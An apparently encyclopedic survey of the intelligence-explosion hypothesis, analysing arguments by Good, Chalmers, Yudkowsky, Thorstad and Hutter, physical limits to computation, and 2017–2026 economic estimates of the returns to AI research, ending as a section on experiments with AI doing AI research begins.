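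Sandberg labelled eighteen models and sets of estimates with the meanings that each one fits. He labelled Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations as accelerating change, self-improving technology and infinite progress, and Kurzweil's as only the first two. He labelled none of the eighteen as an intelligence explosion, so the equations that people cited in support of Good were mostly about something else. Sandberg remarked on the "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this was because such a model would need some understanding of superhuman minds.

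Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, wrote that the intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general speed-up of the economy or technology. For example, Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, and found that output would double within months, even though the model contains nobody more intelligent than a person.

Yudkowsky illustrated the feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on December 2, 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each existing one. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With the same k and no delay, the number would have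 doubled every tenth of a second.

For AI, k stands for the further improvement that results from each improvement. Yudkowsky described three cases:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Suppose performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. An effort of 1,000 units then gives a performance of 6.908. Adding that gain back into the effort raises performance to 6.915, and repeating the step forever adds almost nothing more.
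- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI systems take over a growing share of the world's research, and economic growth speeds up gradually. No single system contributes more than a small fraction of the progress.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with short delays).** An AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

Yudkowsky warned against treating the reactor as evidence about AI, but the reactor does show that the size of each gain and the time it takes are separate quantities, as in the model of successive machines. A chain reaction with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, so even a literal explosion of this kind has no infinity point.

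### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, gave Good's argument its most careful form. He used "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

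1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

Each premise holds only if nothing prevents designers from using their abilities. Chalmers called the possible obstacles "defeaters". They include disasters, resource shortages and a decision not to go ahead, and he thought the last was the most likely.

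For the first premise, he argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate, and that evolution produced intelligence without any foresight. For the second, he argued that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, whereas engineers can extend a machine learning method by improving the algorithm or training for longer.

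The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a system 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 49 steps, intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold.

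Chalmers's version of the argument requires a minimum increase in intelligence at every step. This repairs a weakness in Good's version, which did not specify how much better each machine would be. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. For example, if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that such a series does not meet the minimum his argument requires. That requirement makes the argument valid, but its conclusion depends on whether the minimum can be sustained.

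Chalmers gave little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observed that a fairly small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing "nothing of importance". Twenty-six articles responded to Chalmers, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them focused on the thesis.

Chalmers also reported a parody by a teacher in the audience at Berkeley, who defined a superteacher as one whom people have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a form of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody has the same structure as Good's argument, but few people would accept its conclusion. Chalmers suggested that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains from better teaching. Machine designers can change the brain as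 well as the lessons, but they still need evidence that the gains will continue.

### The speed explosion

Chalmers distinguished this argument from another, which he called the "speed explosion" and traced to Solomonoff. In Solomonoff's equations, however, the number of machine researchers grows, not the speed of each one. In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, AI researchers double computing speed after every two years of their own time. As in the model of successive machines with halving design times, speed becomes infinite in a finite time, here four years.

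Chalmers considered the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion "logically independent", since a machine can think faster without thinking better, but he thought they work well together. In his example, each generation of machines spends two years of its own subjective time designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this continued indefinitely, both speed and intelligence would become infinite within four years of ordinary time.

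With the 10% gains alone, and two years for every generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 98 years. If speed doubles as well, it takes just under four years, but the last generation must design its successor in about 0.2 microseconds. Light travels only 67 metres in that time, so no factory could take part. If speed still doubles but no generation can take less than a month, there is no infinity point. The hundredfold increase still arrives after seven and a half years, so Good's conclusion depends much more on fast steps than on an infinity.

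### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argued that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom had justified the growth their arguments need. He disputed the claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than that of people. He granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level.

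He made two correct objections to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it cannot show that large gains would continue. It also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer.

Bostrom's argument in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes an explicit equation, in which the rate at which intelligence rises equals design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to the intelligence already reached. In the resulting model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures match Moravec's 1999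 equation for people and computers working together, if people alone would double computer speed every 18 months.

To justify the assumption, Bostrom supposed that the capacity of machines had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that the effort had not been constant. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. Research productivity has fallen in other fields too. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. AI researchers would therefore also find that discoveries get harder to make.

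This evidence against an explosion is weaker than it first appears, because harder problems don't slow progress if research effort grows faster than the difficulty. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while an eighteenfold rise in difficulty is only about four doublings. If the researchers were programs whose number rose in proportion to hardware capacity, effort would grow much faster than difficulty. In the extended version of Solomonoff's model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.2, below the threshold of 1, so there would still be an infinity point. The comparison leaves out the time it takes to build chips, but it shows that falling research productivity alone would not stop the feedback.

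Thorstad's better objection is that computing power is not intelligence. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cited Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

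Part of that result depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers had acknowledged that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails. The relevant scale here tracks how quickly a system can design a better system, and neither chess ratings nor the odds of winning do that.

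An intelligence explosion could still happen even if intelligence rises only with the logarithm of computing. If the percentage growth rate of computing is proportional to the designers' intelligence, intelligence still grows exponentially, because each doubling of computing adds a fixed amount to it and the doublings come faster and faster. But if each doubling also takes, say, 1.1 times as much research as the last, intelligence eventually grows roughly with the logarithm of time, which is extremely slow. So Thorstad's two objections are much stronger together than separately.

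The best reply is that more hardware can also run proportionally more copies of an AI researcher, even if it makes each copy only slightly more intelligent. Research could then accelerate enormously without any system becoming a hundred times as intelligent as a person. Chalmers similarly argued in 2012 that a being that could do in one second what hundreds of Manhattan Project scientists did in five years would be far beyond people, even if its algorithms were no better than theirs. Thorstad's narrow hypothesis about intelligence could therefore be false even if much of what people hope or fear from it came true.

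He also argued that bottlenecks would stop the process. If nine-tenths of an algorithm becomes almost instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, it runs at most ten times as fast. Building chip plants, mining materials and generating electricity are slow to change. This is a strong objection to an infinity point, which requires every step to speed up without limit. It is weaker against a large but finite jump, since a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year.

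Thorstad's general claim is that sustained growth of this kind is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence. Someone who accepts Roodman's account of history could reply that world output has accelerated for thousands of years, so further acceleration would be nothing new. But that record concerns output rather than intelligence, and growth in the leading economies stopped speeding up long ago. Thorstad is right that the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom do not show that an explosion is likely, but he has not shown that it is unlikely. Its likelihood depends on how fast research effort grows compared with difficulty, and researchers can try to measure both.

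### The six possible implications

One idea implies another only if there is no possible case in which the first is true and the second is false. Here, "explosion" means that machines improve the design of machines until they far surpass human intelligence, and "the law" means that technology improves double exponentially.

| Proposed implication | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion → infinity point | No | Capability can level off far above the human level or grow exponentially |
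| Infinity point → explosion | No | A population curve can reach infinity without any machines |
| Explosion → law | No | An explosion can follow a long period of slow progress |
| Law → explosion | No | People can keep making computing cheaper without machines that design machines |
| Law → infinity point | No, it rules one out | A double exponential is finite at every date |
| Infinity point → law | Only in a loose sense | The growth rate must rise without limit, but not along Kurzweil's curve |

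In the model of successive machines, an intelligence explosion leads to an infinity point only if capability has no ceiling and the times taken to design the machines add up to a finite total. Good's premises don't guarantee either condition. An infinity point can also occur without an explosion. Von Foerster's curve reached infinity through births alone, and Solomonoff's model reaches it with researchers who never become more intelligent.

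An infinity can result from the choice of scale. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines chess programs whose skill rises steadily toward perfect play. If perfect play scores 1 and a program's skill is I, the measure 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as I approaches 1. A program with a skill of 0.999 scores 1,000 on the new scale and one with 0.9999 scores 10,000, although both play almost perfectly. Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible and the infinity would probably not correspond to any real explosion.

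**Explosion and law.** Sandberg's survey includes a model in which human intelligence is constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Suppose machines gain one unit of design ability a year and people have 100. There is no acceleration for a century. When the machines pass 100 and take over their own design, an explosion can begin, though no earlier trend would have indicated it.

Hutter finds it implausible that a society of programs running on a fixed amount of computing power could have an intelligence explosion, even with better algorithms. If he is right, an explosion needs more hardware, but the hardware does not have to become exponentially cheaper, because people or machines could spend more on it.

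Cheap computing also does not lead to an explosion by itself. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of trillions before 2006 while people were still designing the machines. In Hutter's example, a simple program can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so running it a billion times as fast does not make it play any better. Faster hardware helps only if the program can use the extra computation to make better decisions.

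**Law and infinity point.** These two conflict if both describe the same quantity exactly, since Kurzweil's curve never reaches infinity.

The reverse link is the only partial implication in the table. If the growth rate never exceeded some ceiling g, W could never exceed e^(gt), which is finite at any given time. So a curve that reaches infinity must have a growth rate that rises without limit. In this loose sense it improves "exponentially, at a rising rate", as the law is often summarised. But a hyperbola's growth rate rises differently from Kurzweil's. With W² growth, the rate rises from 10% a year with ten years left to 100% with one year left and 1,200% with one month left.

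### How evidence for one idea bears on another

Even if two ideas are logically independent, the truth of one can make the other more or less likely. Cheaper hardware makes an explosion possible sooner, because more people can afford to train and run a capable AI. It also increases the number of copies of the AI that can run when the explosion starts. If computing per dollar rises by 49% a year, the recent average for AI chips, and the necessary algorithms arrive ten years later than expected, the same budget will pay for about 54 times as many copies. A delay in software could therefore make an eventual explosion more abrupt.

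An explosion would break the trend that people had used to predict its date. Hutter notes that if the argument for a speed explosion is valid, Moore's law "predicts its own break-down", though by an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. A forecaster can use the price of computing to estimate when machines will match human researchers. After that date the trend is no longer reliable, because the people whose work produced it no longer determine how fast computing improves.

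For the same reason, historical trends can hardly confirm or refute Good's argument. It concerns what would happen if machines became better than people at designing machines, and every curve in the historical record comes from a time when people did most of the designing. People who do and don't expect an explosion can all expect steady exponential growth before that point, so observing it gives none of them a reason to change their minds. Sandberg similarly wrote that such data rest on the assumption that a large-scale process is already under way, and can probably neither support nor undermine an intelligence explosion.

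Data on research productivity are more useful, because a problem may be equally hard whoever works on it. Yudkowsky is cautious about such data because people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the brain's basic algorithms, so past returns leave out this feedback. He looked instead to human evolution, where the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder for natural selection. However, the time evolution took is a poor measure of the effort engineers would need, as with Good's comparison of the lizard and the baby.

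### What physics permits

A literal infinity point would require infinite computation or infinite information, and known physics appears to permit neither. Sandberg cites the physicist Jacob Bekenstein's limit on the information that a region of a given size and energy can contain, which is about 10^43 bits for a system of one kilogram and one metre.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform at most about 5.4 × 10^50 logical operations per second on about 10^31 bits. At that speed, it would look from outside like matter at a billion degrees. Each bit could change some ten billion times in the roughly one billionth of a second that light would take to cross the computer, so distant parts would have to work largely independently. Compressing the computer would bring its parts closer together, up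 to the point where it became a black hole.

A leading AI chip of 2023 performed roughly 2 × 10^15 simple arithmetic operations per second. Even if each of them counts as a few hundred logical operations, the chip is about 110 doublings short of the limit. At one doubling every two years, closing that gap would take 220 years. If the first doubling took one year and each later one took half as long as the one before, closing it would take just under two years. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* points out that once a computer reaches the fundamental limits, no amount of ingenuity can make a faster one. But these limits are so remote that we can infer almost nothing from them about how fast growth will be before then. Thorstad emphasises much closer limits, such as the heat that densely packed circuits produce and the size of transistors, which are only about ten times as wide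 as an atom.

Building more computers is subject to a different limit. *Computational capacity of the universe* notes that information cannot travel faster than light. The same limit applies to the builders. A civilisation that expands in all directions at the speed of light can reach a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it started. The annual growth rate of that volume is three divided by the number of years elapsed, which is 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Exponential growth in the use of matter therefore cannot continue forever, however low its rate.

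Physics therefore rules out a literal infinity point, and it prevents the law of accelerating returns from holding forever, at least for computing. It does not refute Good's argument, which requires only that machines can become much more intelligent than people. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the highest possible intelligence. Hutter agrees that humans are unlikely to be near that limit but does not exclude it. He describes a mathematical measure that scores every decision-maker between zero and one, according to how well it achieves goals across all computable environments. The highest score belongs to an idealised agent called AIXI, which no real computer can run. Nobody knows how close people are to the highest score, so the room for improvement could be small or very large.

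### Whether anyone would notice

Hutter also asks who would observe an explosion if it happened. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If the computer running that world becomes faster, the inhabitants, their clocks and their surroundings all speed up together, so nobody inside can tell unless they can see the outside world, which would appear to slow down. If the computer's speed followed a hyperbola to infinity, the inhabitants would live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

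People outside would at first see the programs speed up. They might record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise, so outsiders might eventually see nothing they could recognise as intelligence. In this extreme case speed increases infinitely, but neither group observes an intelligence explosion.

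In his 2012 reply, Chalmers was more inclined to think that people would notice the speedup. A real society would probably contain some processes that had not sped up, and its members could use these for comparison. Better algorithms would also change how they think, not just how fast.

AI researchers in the real world could compare their speed with that of many things around them. If a program thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, waiting one day for a laboratory result is like a person waiting nearly three years. Hutter observes that a mind that speeds up relative to its surroundings receives fewer observations for each hour of thought, so it can think longer about each one. There may be a limit to how much extra thinking can achieve with the same information, and beyond that limit the speed of experiments would determine the speed of progress.

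## The returns to research an explosion would need, 2017 to 2026

When discoveries get harder to make, AI systems that do research can keep speeding up progress only if each discovery adds more research capacity than the next one requires. Economists measure this with the returns to research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, this progress accelerates by itself, and if r is below 1, it slows down. Most recent estimates for AI are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1.

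### Deriving the threshold

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that a program gets out of a given set of chips, and let S be research effort. The usual equation is a version of the one that Kremer adapted from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = kA^(1−β)S^λ

Here k is a constant that sets the units, and λ (lambda) measures the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly the work gets harder, as in the extended version of Solomonoff's model, which concerned chips instead of software. Dividing the right-hand side by A gives the percentage growth rate, kS^λ/A^β.

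If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. S is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. In that case the model has an infinity point too, because it is Sandberg's general law with φ = 1 + λ − β.

The table shows three cases with β = 1. All times are multiples of the time the first doubling takes.

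| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7.7 |
| 1 | the same | 10 | 20 | never |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 | 101 | never |

If the first doubling takes six months, software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about three years at r = 1.2 and in about ten years at r = 0.8.

The same r can produce a more or less abrupt acceleration, depending on λ and β. With β = 1, an r of 1.2 requires λ = 1.2, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and infinity comes after 15 times the length of the first doubling instead of 7.7 times.

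### Estimates from historical data

Researchers estimate r from periods when people did the research and efficiency grew at a steady percentage rate. That rate, kS^λ/A^β, stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort, S, equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, A. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors used this ratio in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. β is therefore above zero, but r can still be well above 1. The semiconductor figures that Thorstad cited give an r of about 5.

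Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) describe in *Estimating Idea Production* how much such results depend on the choice of data. Researchers have measured effort in dollars or full-time staff, and output in patents or productivity. Efficiency is easier to define for software, as the computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Erdil and co-authors estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess.

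Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, concluded that if AI systems could carry out all of AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without additional chips. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central r of 1.2 to estimate how fast and large such an explosion might be, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published separate estimates for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compiled these results and added a new one.

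| Source | Data | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Four series for AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
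| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models | about 1 | none |

The seven estimates use overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For example, Tadepalli uses the same 2024 analysis of language models as Cunningham and colleagues. That analysis found that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance fell by about two-thirds each year.

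Tadepalli's own figure shows how fragile the result is. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year by growth in AI companies' staff of about 2.4-fold. The efficiency estimate combines four measures: the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, the computing power needed to train language models, the same for computer vision, and the gains in language models that do not depend on the size of the training run. Dividing each one separately by staff growth gives an r of 1.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1, in that order. The periods also differ, as the data on running prices cover only April 2024 to November 2025, while staff growth is measured since late 2022.

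### Tasks left to people

The derivation above assumes that AI can do every part of research. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled what happens when it can do only some. In their model, producing anything requires many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks complement one another, a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. As the automated tasks become cheap, the remaining ones take up a growing share of costs and limit how fast total output can grow. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli explains that this is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

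Tadepalli applied the model to AI research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, even unlimited AI effort on them can raise research to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times its level without AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, σ is zero and the limit is tenfold, because people can concentrate on the remaining tenth. At σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the limit is about 370-fold. Research may therefore be able to increase hugely even if AI can't do a few of the tasks.

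The limit set by human tasks also rises as AI learns to do more. Tadepalli shows that an explosion is possible without full automation if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough. This requires the return on capability, as well as the return on efficiency, to exceed 1. The return on capability is the number of times the limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Tadepalli estimated the return on capability using tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could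 do before. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

If that is right, efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, and 49% produced an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

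The capability estimate is the less convincing half, because it assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Choosing which experiment to run might take a person an hour but be harder for an AI than a coding job that takes a person a week.

In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus looked across the whole economy for signs that rapid progress in computing was bringing an economic singularity, by which he meant a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth. The answer depended on whether information technology could substitute for other inputs. If it could, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Most of his tests were negative. A few found trends consistent with a singularity, but these were so slow that the economy would take about a century to reach it.

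More recent evidence does not clearly change that conclusion. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But tests of the whole economy could miss the early stages of a software explosion, because AI might improve rapidly at writing better algorithms, which are easy to check, but slowly at most other work.

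### Chips and experiments

The main objection to an explosion on fixed hardware is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. Testing a new way to train a model means training models, which takes computing power. If AI companies gained a million researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the threshold changes. In their model, labour and computing power combine to produce research effort, and σ now measures how easily one replaces the other:

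- **σ above 1.** Extra labour can largely make up for scarce computing power, for instance through better experimental design. The threshold is still r = 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** More labour always helps, but only in proportion to its share in research, so r must be higher.
- **σ below 1.** Fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort. An explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

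*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives an example of the middle case, using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In the model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, with exponents that were chosen rather than measured. If only labour grows with software efficiency, r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. The estimates of r also need correcting, because dividing efficiency growth by staff growth attributes to staff some progress that came from additional chips. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, staff 2.4-fold and computing power for experiments threefold, the return on all inputs together is about 0.95, and the part due to labour is about 0.5. On these assumptions, AI researchers on fixed hardware would make ever slower progress.

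Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages, and got a σ of 2.58, which would make computing power and labour good substitutes. They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Such experiments have become more expensive as models have grown, even though computation has become cheaper. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

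Neither figure is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. Under that assumption the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

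Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Their argument holds if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to grow with the best models, because the same algorithms make those models more powerful and useful experiments more demanding. AI researchers could avoid this problem by getting steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. Whether they can is probably the most important open question about fixed hardware.

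Training a new system from scratch also takes months, which would rule out an infinity point if that time could not keep shrinking. Eth and Davidson suggest more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. Companies can also buy more chips with the revenue from better AI, which weakens the objection over longer periods. But Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback to be slower than feedback through software.

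### Why fast progress does not reveal r

Software efficiency has improved very quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed AI models that had taken different tests on a single scale of capability, and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities. He also wrote that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models have typically been too high. If those estimates are too high, outsiders have attributed some of the gains from software to computing power.

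Faster progress raises r only if research effort has not risen just as fast. With a sixfold gain in efficiency each year, r is 1.6 if research effort triples and 0.8 if it grows tenfold. Outsiders know little about how fast effort is growing. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues still assume that total effort triples each year, because they think this use remains a small part of research spending.

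The choice of efficiency measure also matters. Between 2019 and 2026, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year. That comparison uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

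Some algorithmic gains also depend on growing hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of it came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. If hardware stopped growing, the scale-dependent changes would stop producing further gains. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips. Researchers with fixed hardware might look for different ones.

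Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this weakens the case for an explosion, but only slightly. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which leaves little time for growing hardware to inflate the result. This argument supports the companies' internal figures well, but it is weaker for the published estimates of r, several of which use data covering a decade or more.

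Progress can also speed up because of a single new method. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies introduced models trained to reason through problems. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Each company's progress roughly doubled in speed once and then continued at a steady rate. This pattern fits companies adopting reasoning training at different times better than a feedback loop, which should keep increasing the speed.

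METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in research computing power. Sudden speed-ups like this also make the usual formula for r unreliable, because the formula requires steady growth.

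### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the whole loop, from better software to more capable AI to more research. They measured capability in points on Epoch AI's index. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If r is about 1, research effort must double for efficiency to double again. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would therefore have to double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

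The actual gain appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had raised their productivity fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only one part of research.

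At 9% a point, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so the loop cannot sustain itself. If people and chips kept increasing at a steady rate, though, this feedback would still eventually make software improve about 2.3 times as fast as it otherwise would.

Cunningham and colleagues believe that each additional point is now worth more than it used to be, so the average may also understate the current value of a point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold.

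Progress could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate at first, but even if that process eventually needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double.

AI companies could narrow the uncertainty with data they already have. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic begins to publish how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates computing power. Tadepalli notes that the company rated the automation of 378 categories of research work but released only the totals. Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct test, in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compares their progress. The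 test would be expensive, and they suggest replacing human labour with AI labour to reduce the cost.

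## Experiments on AI doing AI research, 2023 to 2026

The returns to research matter for an intelligence explosion only if AI systems can do the research. Good's ultraintelligent machine could do it by definition, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether real systems can.

An experiment can show that AI speeds up a task, that it speeds up overall progress, or that progress is speeding itself up. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code, and AI makes coding ten times as fast. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, so overall progress is only about 1.8 times as fast. The speedup may stay at 1.8 indefinitely. Progress speeds itself up only if the team builds a better AI that increases the speedup, and the next AI increases it again.

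### Tasks with a fixed score

In 2024 METR gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high.

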